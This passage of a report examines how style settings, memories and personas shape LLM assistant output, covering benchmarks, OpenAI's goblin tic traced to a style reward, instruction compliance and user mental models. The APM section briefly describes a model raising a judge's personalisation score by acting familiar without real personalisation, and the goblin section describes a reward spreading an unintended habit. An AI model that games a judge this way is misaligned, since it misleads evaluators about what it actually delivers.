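*BenchPreS* (2026) found the same trade-off in a setting closer to the staff email. It tests whether models hold back stored preferences in formal communication. Models that applied preferences more often where they were appropriate also misapplied them more often. Models therefore seem to differ mainly in how strongly they apply preferences, and less in how well they recognise when a preference is appropriate. A manager who switched to a model that put fewer misplaced jokes in staff emails might also get fewer jokes in newsletters, where they were wanted.

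### Why style is hard to score

Many of these studies score style by comparing words, which can reward a shared topic. ROUGE-1, for example, can be calculated as:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in text 1 + words in text 2)

Suppose the manager once wrote "Hi all! Printer 3 is down. Fix coming Tuesday." These two invented texts are candidates for a match:

- "Printer 3 is down. We expect a repair on Tuesday." It shares five words with the original and scores 2 × 5 / (9 + 10) = 0.53.
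- "Hi all! Car park is shut. Back open Friday." It shares three words and scores 2 × 3 / (9 + 9) = 0.33.

The second text sounds more like the manager, but the first scores higher because it is about the printer.

In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well common measures detect style. They used each measure to pick which of two texts was closer in style to a reference text. In the easiest condition, one text was by the reference text's author and the other was a different kind of writing, such as song lyrics instead of news. In a harder one, both were the same kind of writing but by different authors. In the hardest, a model wrote both texts in response to the same request, but was given a sample of the author's writing for only one of them.

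| Measure | Different kinds of writing | Different authors | With and without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BLEU) | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Style embedding (StyleDistance) | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| Judge model (GPT-4.1) | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |

Random guessing would be 50% accurate. Accuracy fell as the candidates became more alike in kind and content, which suggests that the measures had relied partly on differences in kind and content. Style embeddings, which are meant to represent style as numbers, lost the most accuracy. The hardest condition, where the candidates were most alike, matters most to someone testing a writing assistant.

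Part of the drop may have another cause, because Jangra and colleagues assume that the text written with a sample is closer to the author's style. If the model imitated the author badly, there was little difference for any measure to detect. Combining several measures worked better than most of them did alone, but it can't make up for poor imitation.

Judge models can also score a familiar manner as personalisation. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user. This raised a judge's personalisation score from 0.81 to 1.78. Both scores are low, but none of the increase reflected actual personalisation.

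Their benchmark avoids this by making preferences arbitrary. In one run, users who write enthusiastically might prefer persuasive replies, and in another they might prefer unpersuasive ones. A hidden table C turns a user's traits a into preferences p, and the reward weights the judge's score J for each quality of a reply y by those preferences:

p = C × a

reward = sum of (pⱼ × Jⱼ(y)) over all qualities j

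Each entry in C is as likely to be positive as negative. If a judge gives every reply 8 for persuasiveness, the score adds 8 points in some runs and subtracts 8 in others, so the average is zero. A model can average above zero only by learning from the users' earlier messages.

The best method Spohn and colleagues tested used a trained classifier to predict a user's preferred style, then put that style into the system prompt as an ordinary instruction. With Qwen3.5-27B, its replies beat unpersonalised ones 1.79 times as often as they lost to them. When they supplied the correct preference instead of a prediction, the ratio was 2.88, so working out the preference was a large part of the difficulty. Methods that looked for similar users and borrowed their preferences had a ratio of about 1.17. The embeddings used in that search often matched users by topic, which is also a weakness of searching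 for writing samples.

The arbitrary preferences make the test fair but less realistic. An enthusiastic writer may well like enthusiastic replies, and an assistant could reasonably start from that guess. The benchmark does not reward that guess, so its scores measure how well a method learns from evidence about users and may understate how well it would suit real users.

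## Evidence from chatbots in public use

In the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance what to measure, so they could miss side effects they hadn't thought of. Companies that run chatbots can search millions of real replies and sometimes find unexpected effects. However, they choose what to publish, and outsiders rarely see the full prompt behind a reply. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of a style setting that changed content, in this case mentions of goblins.

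### How a style setting spread goblins through ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so the company checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and those of "gremlin" by 52%.

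The numbers didn't seem alarming at the time. They rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that many of the mentions came from users who had selected the Nerdy personality. This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The ratio of mentions per reply, Nerdy against all others, is:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy replies therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as replies without that setting. The system prompt for Nerdy described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and asked for playful language, but the parts that OpenAI published don't mention creatures. Some of the difference could come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more often.

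OpenAI found another cause in the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model's replies get automatic scores, called rewards, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One of OpenAI's rewards was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. The company compared replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that this reward tended to give higher scores to replies with those words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. Users' interests can't explain the difference, because the compared replies answered the same task. The percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

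OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins became more common with the prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. To use invented numbers, mentions might have doubled from 100 to 200 per 10,000 replies with the prompt, and from 2 to 4 per 10,000 without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. This is plausible, but OpenAI does not describe a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have tested it directly.

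OpenAI describes a loop that could have reinforced the habit:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a creature word.
3. The model uses such words more often in its training replies.
4. OpenAI reuses some of these replies in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the words.

If the reused examples no longer include the Nerdy prompt, nothing in them links the mentions of goblins to that personality. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

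OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI therefore added a developer instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, for users who want the references to creatures back.

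This leak differs from the conflicts in the staff email, which arise when the model generates text. The competing influences in the email are all in the prompt, which the manager could edit to change the result. GPT-5.5's goblins, however, came from training. A user who disliked them had no Nerdy setting to turn off, and may never have used that setting.

### Keeping a trained habit within one persona

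Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small models. They fine-tuned each model on replies containing the word "goblin", always with the same system prompt, and then tested it with other prompts. They measured how far the habit stayed with its training prompt:

narrowness = goblin rate with the training prompt − average goblin rate with other prompts

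When Qwen3-4B was trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies with that prompt and 39.4% of replies with other prompts. The gap between the two rates, called narrowness, was only 16.6 points. With a training prompt called "Playful Mentor", narrowness was 61.9 points, so the habit was largely limited to the training prompt.

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference with a default persona that influences a model's replies under every prompt. Training with a prompt that produces something close to this default changes the default too, so the habit spreads. They tested this idea by comparing the models' activations under 15 prompts before training. The further a prompt was from the default, the narrower the habit tended to be. The correlation, averaged over goblins and three other habits, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

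On this account, the spread in ChatGPT is a little surprising, because the Nerdy prompt also describes a playful mentor. Reusing replies in fine-tuning may explain it. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained the same habit again with other prompts, average narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Goblins in OpenAI's general training data could have had a similar effect. But the comparison is loose, because OpenAI's models are much larger and their habit began with a reward instead of examples.

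Zhao and colleagues also found a way to contain the habit. They added a penalty to the training whenever the model's behaviour without a system prompt moved away from that of the original model:

| Model | Training | Mentions goblins with the training prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | with penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
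| Llama-3.1-8B | with penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

OpenAI had to notice the creature words before it could filter them out. The penalty doesn't depend on knowing which word will spread, so it might also limit habits that nobody has noticed yet.

### The instruction to stop using em dashes

The Codex instruction uses a prompt to counter a trained habit. ChatGPT users had long tried to do the same with the em dash, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that ChatGPT used to produce em dashes even when users asked it not to.

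When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, its executive Fidji Simo acknowledged the problem in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, writing that custom instructions "didn't always work the way they should". Simo gave the examples of ChatGPT ignoring a ban on em dashes and its personality drifting during a conversation. Simo promised that the new model would keep following custom instructions over several turns.

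OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), illustrates the improvement with a user who asks for replies of exactly six words. GPT-5 follows the rule at first, but adds two paragraphs when the user asks where to travel. GPT-5.1 keeps to six words throughout. Its last reply, on why the user should visit the places it suggested, is "Scenery culture cuisine climate friendly locals." This follows the rule but loses some clarity, because "climate friendly" could be read as describing the locals.

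On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" if users ban em dashes in their custom instructions. Digital Trends quoted the post and added that a request typed into the chat might still fail. According to heise's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI confirmed the improvement on Threads but said it applied only to users who put the ban in their custom instructions. ChatGPT would still use em dashes by default.

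These statements don't include a compliance rate. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, provides some independent figures from essays on ten everyday topics. One set of prompts had no restrictions. Another banned markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. A third banned both markdown and em dashes. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words:

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 |
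|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.75 | 11.51 | 8.46 | 8.66 |
| No markdown | 0.15 | 8.20 | 0.19 | 4.75 |
| No markdown or em dashes | 0.00 | 3.86 | 0.00 | 1.57 |

GPT-4.1 still used about 3.8 em dashes per 1,000 words when explicitly told not to use any, more than the average of 3.23 that Freeburg found in eight published essays by people. When the essays were intended to be 5,000 words long, its rate under the ban rose to 6.97.

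GPT-5.4 fully followed the ban on em dashes, but it rarely used them even without one. Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence that a model can follow an instruction against a strong habit. Its em dashes also nearly disappeared when the prompt banned only markdown, so an instruction about format also removed punctuation that a writer may have wanted to keep.

Freeburg put the ban in the request, used no system prompt and didn't test GPT-5.1, so the figures can't confirm what Altman said about custom instructions. But they show that by early 2026, one of OpenAI's models could follow the ban when it was part of an ordinary request, at least on this small set of topics.

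### Personalisation that works one day and not the next

Some users still find custom instructions unreliable with newer models. In *Why does personalization work perfectly one day and get ignored the next?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, ginasandra describes using GPT-5.5 with instructions such as "use quick and clever humor". After a change to the settings, a new chat the next day would have the right tone, but in a later chat the instructions would seem like "just a suggestion". The model would explain the user's feelings or summarise their day, although they had told it not to summarise.

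This is one person's experience, and even hundreds of such posts wouldn't show how often personalisation fails, because people whose settings work have little reason to post. The complaint does add to Simo's account of a personality that drifted within a conversation, because ginasandra describes differences between new chats with the same settings.

Several things could cause such differences. A model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a joke one day and an analysis the next. A stored memory might include a request for a more serious tone, or the user might have raised a more serious subject. ChatGPT can also automatically send requests to different models. The post doesn't show which of these applied, because the user saw the replies but not the full prompts. Someone replied on the forum and promised to pass the feedback on, but didn't explain the cause.

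Timing was another possible cause before November 2025, because changes to the base style or custom instructions affected only new conversations. At the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI said these changes would apply to ongoing chats too. The help page still describes both behaviours, so one of its descriptions is probably out of date. If so, a manager who deletes "playful" should see the effect in last week's chat.

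### A field experiment with two personas

A company can reduce this uncertainty by assigning a setting at random. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore, in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*. In December 2025, the platform gave 4,865 new users a "relational" persona and 4,721 a "non-relational" one, and kept each user's persona fixed for 18 days. Both groups used the same model, with about 8 billion parameters, and could ask it for advice, images, videos, slides or reports.

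System prompts defined the personas. The relational persona was to use a warm voice, acknowledge the user's feelings or intentions before answering, say "we" and check how the user felt about the conversation. The non-relational persona was to write short, confident sentences, put the answer first and use many bullet points. Users didn't choose their persona, so differences in taste can't explain the results, though they might explain some of the goblins in Nerdy chats.

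Users with the relational persona had 24.2% more rounds of conversation with the chatbot, where a round is one user message and its reply. This was about 2.3 extra rounds per user, compared with an overall average of 10.8. They also started 8.1% more sessions and received 12.3% more files. Although most of the prompt concerned the chatbot's manner, it changed how much people used the service and how much the service produced for them.

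The effect depended on what users wanted when they arrived. Li and colleagues sorted them by their first message, which they wrote before seeing any reply from the persona:

| First message | Rounds in the first session | Files in the first session |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a concrete task | no significant change | no significant change |
| Social or emotional conversation | +16.0% | no significant change |
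| Asks for information or ideas | +15.9% | +18.7% |

The persona made no clear difference in the first session for people who came with a specific job. But in later sessions that began with a task, they also exchanged more messages and received more files with the persona. A firm that tested a persona only on people's first requests could miss this.

The differences between groups are less certain than the published significance levels suggest. People sent 11.2 messages on average, with a standard deviation of 42.6, and the main statistical model for message counts assumes much less variation than that. Li and colleagues repeated the overall analysis with a simpler regression and still found an increase, but they don't report the same check for the three kinds of first message.

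More use doesn't necessarily mean better service either. A chatbot that asks how the user feels invites another message, whether or not the user needs to send one. Some of the extra files could also be unwanted drafts, although Li and colleagues found no significant change in repeated files for the same goal during first sessions. They didn't measure whether users got what they wanted.

Random assignment shows that the difference between the two prompts caused the extra use, but not which lines were responsible, because the prompts differed in warmth, sentence length, format and the order of an answer. The study also had no group without a persona, so part of the gap may come from the non-relational prompt discouraging use.

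The logs probably contain conflicts like those in the staff email. Some users with the relational persona must have asked for brief answers when the system prompt specified long, flowing sentences and an opening remark about their feelings. Li and colleagues classified the users' messages by purpose and counted the files, but they didn't check whether the replies followed the user's style or the system prompt's.

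## Why users find the result hard to predict, and how to test it

The forum user whose humour setting worked one day and not the next could see only the replies. To predict the next reply, the user would have needed to know what the model received, which part of it affected the reply, and whether one good chat was typical. Studies suggest that people often misjudge all three.

### What people expect from a prompt

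Early research dealt with instructions that people wrote themselves. In *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) had ten people without experience in prompt design try to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. The participants tried ideas as they came up instead of testing them systematically. They expected the chatbot to take instructions much as a person would and tended to generalise from a single success or failure.

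*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulty to three gaps. Users may not know what the model can do (the capability gap), how to tell it what they want (the instruction gap) or what output to expect (the intentionality gap). These gaps arise because a prompt can ask for almost anything and the same prompt can produce different results, whereas a "bold" button does only one thing, so users can picture the result before they click. Someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor", for example, may not realise that the model also needs to know the occasion, the length and the kind of humour. The framework draws on cognitive science and doesn't measure how often each gap causes trouble. The manager at the printing firm mainly has an intentionality gap, because "playful" is easy to type but hard to picture in an email about redundancies.

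In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot, then predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, formality and humour. The researchers scored the same traits from the activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, at the end of the prompt. People who predicted more of a trait generally got a higher score for it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. But for 11 of 15 traits, the average prediction differed reliably from the average score. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less formal, less serious and less sycophantic.

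These scores describe the model's internal activity before it writes anything, so they may not match how its replies read. Short prompts also scored higher than longer ones with the same meaning. Karny and colleagues had to convert the predictions and the scores to a common scale, and the choice of scale affects the size of the errors but has little effect on the correlations. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can tell a more empathetic prompt from a less empathetic one than it is of exactly how over-optimistic they are.

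### Not knowing what the model received

Some users predict the result wrongly because they are mistaken about what the prompt contains. Products assemble the prompt out of users' sight, and what they include can depend on the command, as it did in GhostWriter. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most companies also keep their system prompts secret. Even a published prompt can change quickly. In July 2025, xAI changed the instructions for its Grok assistant several times within a week, adding and removing lines about humour, vulgarity and political correctness. A user who noticed a new tone that week could easily have attributed it to the model or to their own wording.

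Users find memory even harder to follow. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT's memory feature. Some believed memory lasted only as long as one chat. Others thought their conversations became part of the model's training data. A third group thought the feature summarised or selected information, which is closer to how such features work. Many said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

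Some participants acted on these beliefs by opening a new chat to "reset" a model that was stuck on a flawed instruction. A new chat leaves out the old conversation but may keep stored memories, so a manager who opened one to get rid of the jokes could still have "playful" stored as a memory. The interviews show the range of beliefs but not how common each one is.

Users may know that a product stores memories without knowing what those memories contain. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 17 of 20 participants were familiar with ChatGPT's personalisation. The 14 who had saved memories reviewed them and found them generally accurate, but several noticed entries that were outdated or came from one-off conversations. Some entries also go well beyond stated preferences. An example in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) records that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of limited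 access to doctors and a lack of money.

A memory can even record something the user never said. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a test in which an assistant made a suggestion and the user, instead of accepting it, asked when their passport would expire. The memory tool LangMem stored the suggestion as the user's preference. A user couldn't have predicted this even if they remembered all their requests perfectly. In another case, a different tool, A-Mem, stored the conversation correctly but didn't retrieve it when the assistant needed it. So even a user who can see every stored memory can't tell from the list which ones entered a particular prompt.

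### Not knowing which part mattered

Even if the manager could read the whole prompt, they would have to guess which part made the email sound the way it did. The outcome can change with the wording that joins two instructions or with the choice of model.

People who can't easily tell which part of a prompt affected the result may change the wrong part. Some participants in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), who asked a model for help with software, didn't seem to recognise that their wording affected the quality of the answer. One thought the model worked the "same as a search engine". *Substance Beats Style* studied beginners who wrote prompts for code. The students got stuck making trivial edits, even though the information in a prompt predicted whether it would succeed. Poor technical vocabulary was only correlated with failure.

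These tasks had right answers, so the result may not apply to tone. But a manager could make a similar mistake by changing "playful" to "light-hearted" and then to "fun", when it would be more useful to add "this email tells people that they may lose their jobs".

Combinations of settings are also hard to predict. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people who adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders asked for feedback on the combined effect of their settings, such as a title like "Blunt Expert". One participant in *Neural Transparency* had a similar problem when they wanted to make small adjustments to a written prompt. They found that changing it "completely changed the character more than I anticipated".

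### Generalising from one good result

The manager may have gotten several good newsletters with "playful" in the style box. Those results show that the word works in newsletters with that model and template, but the manager might conclude that it works in general. Even the same prompt can produce a different tone next time.

More experience with a chatbot doesn't always correct such conclusions. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, had 246 people read a chatbot's system prompt and rate six traits, chat with it for ten minutes, then rate the traits again. The researchers compared the ratings with scores from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, both on a scale from −1 to +1:

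error = square root of the average of (rating − score)² over the six traits

In the first session, the average error (where 0 is perfect) rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 afterwards for an ordinary assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a chatbot that could play different characters. Participants who completed two such sessions without extra information rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher at the end on a seven-point scale, an increase that was only just statistically significant.

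The error may not be a good measure of what users care about. One participant called a chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and its replies did read as supportive, although its empathy score was negative after every message. For someone who wants a supportive email, the participant's reading may be a better guide than the activations. The growth in confidence is more worrying for users of personalised prompts, because someone who feels sure of a setting has less reason to test it.

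### Measuring the influence of a source

Software with access to a model's token probabilities can measure what a piece of text in the prompt contributes. He, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Context Steering*, run the model twice at each step, once with the context and once without it. They use "context" for any information about the user, such as "I am a toddler", so a style setting could also take this place. The influence of the context on a possible next token x is the same difference that the sliders in Malleable Prompting use:

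F(x) = log P(x | context, prompt, text so far) − log P(x | prompt, text so far)

Suppose the manager's style box raises the probability that the next word is "chat" from 0.02 to 0.10. With natural logarithms, the influence is:

F = ln 0.10 − ln 0.02 = ln 5 ≈ 1.61

The score is positive if the context made the word more likely, negative if it made the word less likely, and zero if it had no effect. The logarithm measures ratios, so a rise from 0.002 to 0.010 would also score 1.61, even though the word would still be rare.

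To strengthen or weaken personalisation, the software multiplies this difference by a number λ and adds it to the ordinary log probability:

adjusted score = log P(x | context, prompt, text so far) + λ × F(x)

It then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. If every word other than "chat" loses probability in the same proportion when the style box is present, the example gives these values:

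| λ | Effect on personalisation | Probability of "chat" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | removed | 2% |
| −0.5 | weakened | 4.5% |
| 0 | normal | 10% |
| 1 | strengthened | 38% |
| 2 | strengthened further | 77% |

To check that readers notice the effect, He and colleagues had 15 people rate 70 film descriptions written by Llama 2 7B for fans of various genres. Higher values of λ led to higher ratings for personalisation, with a correlation of 0.67.

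The content changed too. When a fan of comedies asked about the science-fiction film *Blade Runner 2049*, the ordinary reply warned that it might not make them laugh. At λ = 3, the reply looked for humour in the film and praised one actor's "dry wit". Accuracy on a separate question-answering test fell by 4.6% at the same setting.

### From one word to a whole text

A score for one word can't show which source shaped the email, partly because each score is calculated with the earlier words held fixed. If the style box leads the model to open with "Hi team!", the next sentence will probably be casual whether or not the style box is still there. The later words then get low scores, even though the style box caused the opening that made them casual.

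Adding up the scores of all the words partly solves this. The sum equals the log probability of the whole text with the style box minus its log probability without it. But the sum still describes one source at a time, and its value depends on what else is in the prompt.

Suppose that both the style box and the manager's custom instructions ask for a warm tone, and that the probability of opening with "Hi" is as follows (the numbers are invented):

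| In the prompt | Probability of "Hi" |
|---|---|
| neither instruction | 0.05 |
| the style box only | 0.60 |
| custom instructions only | 0.60 |
| both | 0.62 |

If the manager removes only the style box from the full prompt, the probability falls from 0.62 to 0.60, so the style box has an influence of ln(0.62 / 0.60) ≈ 0.03. Removing only the custom instructions gives the same score. Yet removing both changes the log probability by ln(0.62 / 0.05) ≈ 2.52. With a tool that tested one source at a time, the manager would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

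He and colleagues can combine several contexts with their method, but they acknowledge that they don't know how to make different contexts guide different parts of a text. The manager would want that control, to make the greeting warm and the dates precise.

### Tracing a text back to a source

The calculation also works in reverse. Given a finished text and a list of candidate contexts, the software computes how probable the text would be under each one. If all candidates are equally likely beforehand, then:

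P(candidate | text) = P(text | candidate) / sum of P(text | c) over all candidates c

Suppose a draft has a log probability of −40 if the prompt asks for a playful tone and −43 if it asks for a formal one. The playful instruction then gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. The method compares only these two instructions, so it would still select one of them even if the tone came from the model's default style.

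He and colleagues tested this on hateful tweets whose message was implied, not stated. For each tweet, the method had to choose which of two or three implied statements lay behind it. They compared it with a language model and with people who did the same task:

| Target of the tweets | Guessing | Context Steering | Language model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 50% | 82% | 50% | 88% |
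| Immigrants | 33% | 47% | 37% | 64% |
| Muslims | 50% | 60.5% | 62% | 63% |

The method did much better than guessing for one group and only moderately better for the others. These figures are also weak evidence of its accuracy on a writing assistant's prompts, because people, not prompted models, wrote the tweets. The highlighted words in Malleable Prompting are a closer comparison, but they were also only a rough guide.

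Comparing two contrasting versions of a text is especially useful for separating style from context. The statement "I am of low STEM proficiency" describes the user's level, but it also makes science a likely topic. He and colleagues therefore compare it with "I am of high STEM proficiency", so that the effect of the shared topic largely cancels out. Similarly, a researcher could measure the influence of the redundancy notice's formal tone by comparing the notice with a chatty version containing the same facts. Deleting the notice would remove the facts along with the tone.

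### A test with two styles and two contexts

Most users can't see token probabilities, but they can compare finished texts. The simplest useful test crosses two styles with two contexts, which gives four combinations. The manager could compare "warm, playful, short sentences" with an empty style box, and the redundancy notice with an announcement of the summer party:

1. Choose one trait and decide how to score it. Here it is playfulness, from 0 (none) to 10 (very playful).
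2. Write both announcements in the same formal tone and at about the same length, so that they differ mainly in their subject.
3. Generate at least five emails for each combination, with the same request and the same model. Start a new chat each time and turn memory off, unless memory is the thing to test.
4. Mix up the 20 emails and have someone score them without knowing which style setting produced them.
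5. Average the scores for each combination.

The scorer will recognise the subject of each email, but hiding the style setting still prevents them from giving higher scores just because they know an email was meant to be playful. These results are invented:

| Announcement | Style box | Scores of five emails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer party | empty | 2, 3, 3, 4, 3 | 3 |
| Summer party | playful | 8, 7, 9, 8, 8 | 8 |
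| Redundancies | empty | 1, 1, 0, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Redundancies | playful | 1, 1, 2, 5, 1 | 2 |

The playful setting adds 5 points to the party emails (8 − 3) but only 1 point to the redundancy emails (2 − 1). The effect of the style therefore depends on the context, which statisticians call an interaction. Its size is the difference between the two effects:

interaction = (8 − 3) − (2 − 1) = 4

If the playful redundancy emails had averaged 6, the setting would have added 5 points in both contexts and the interaction would be 0. The manager could then have predicted the result from the party emails. In the table, the setting adds 5 points to the party emails but only 1 to the redundancy emails, so its average effect of 3 points is inaccurate for both.

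One of the playful redundancy emails scored 5. A manager who generated only that email would conclude that the setting is dangerous, while a manager who generated only one of the others would think it harmless. The individual scores therefore matter as well as the average, and for an email about job losses, the occasional bad draft may matter more.

Five emails per combination are enough to detect a large interaction but not a small effect. In this example, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.9 points, so a 4-point interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1-point effect on the redundancy emails has a standard error of about 0.8, so the setting might have no effect on them, and the manager would need more emails to find out.

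The test also has limits that more emails can't fix. It shows that the combination matters, but not whether the model toned down the jokes because of the subject or because of particular words in the notice. It covers only the trait that the manager chose, so a setting that passes the test for playfulness could still remove facts from the email. A second score, such as the number of required facts present, would reveal that without any new emails. The result may no longer hold after the company updates the model or the template.

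### The evidence for three design remedies

One proposal for making the result easier to predict is for products to show users the assembled prompt. Most of the 109 users whom Neumann and colleagues surveyed wanted transparency about system prompts and some control over them. Nobody seems to have tested whether reading the assembled prompt improves predictions, but it would at least correct false beliefs about what the model received. The manager, for example, would see that the words "if relevant" come before the notice in the template. Companies have reasons for secrecy, such as protecting their methods and making safeguards harder to evade, but these don't apply to the user's own settings and memories.

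Participants in *Biased or Personalized?* spotted outdated entries once they looked, which gives some indirect support for showing users their memories. But users differ in how much checking they want to do. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, one user wanted to be asked before the chatbot used a memory, while another preferred a list in which they could mark entries as outdated or wrong.

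Karny and colleagues tested a different kind of transparency, a chart of the traits a chatbot is likely to show. In their 2025 experiment, people who saw the chart trusted their chatbots more than those who didn't (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7) and rated the chart very helpful. But they didn't revise their prompts more often, end up with different chatbots or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. Participants predicted the traits before seeing the chart, so the experiment couldn't show whether it made those predictions more accurate. A display that increases trust without improving predictions could leave users worse off.

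The larger experiment in 2026 had better results. The charts reduced the error in people's ratings by about a third of a standard deviation, and a chart that changed after every message helped more than a fixed one. People who saw a chart didn't become more confident in their predictions. However, the charts displayed the same activation scores that the researchers used to grade the ratings. Participants had to judge a whole conversation, so they couldn't copy one number, but they could still see much of the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that they became better at judging how the text would read.

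Another proposal is for the model to report conflicts. A note such as "I left out 'playful'" would show the manager which instruction the model dropped, at least for that draft. Capable models can often detect contradictions, but in *ConInstruct*, telling them to ask about conflicts also led to many needless questions. No one seems to have tested whether conflict reports help people predict the next result. The reports would also miss many side effects, since "warm" can change an email's content without contradicting anything.

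The easiest remedy is an explicit priority rule, such as "today's request overrides your saved style". It would let users predict the outcome without understanding the model, provided that they know the rule and the model follows it. Participants in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* called prompt guidelines "not necessary" because they found it faster to try things out, so a rule on a help page might reach few people. A short line next to the style box would probably reach more. Models have also differed greatly in how often they follow the higher-ranking instruction, so before adding that line, a developer could run the two-by-two test with a playful or serious saved style and a request for a playful or serious email. If the rule works, the tone of the emails should match the request in all four combinations.
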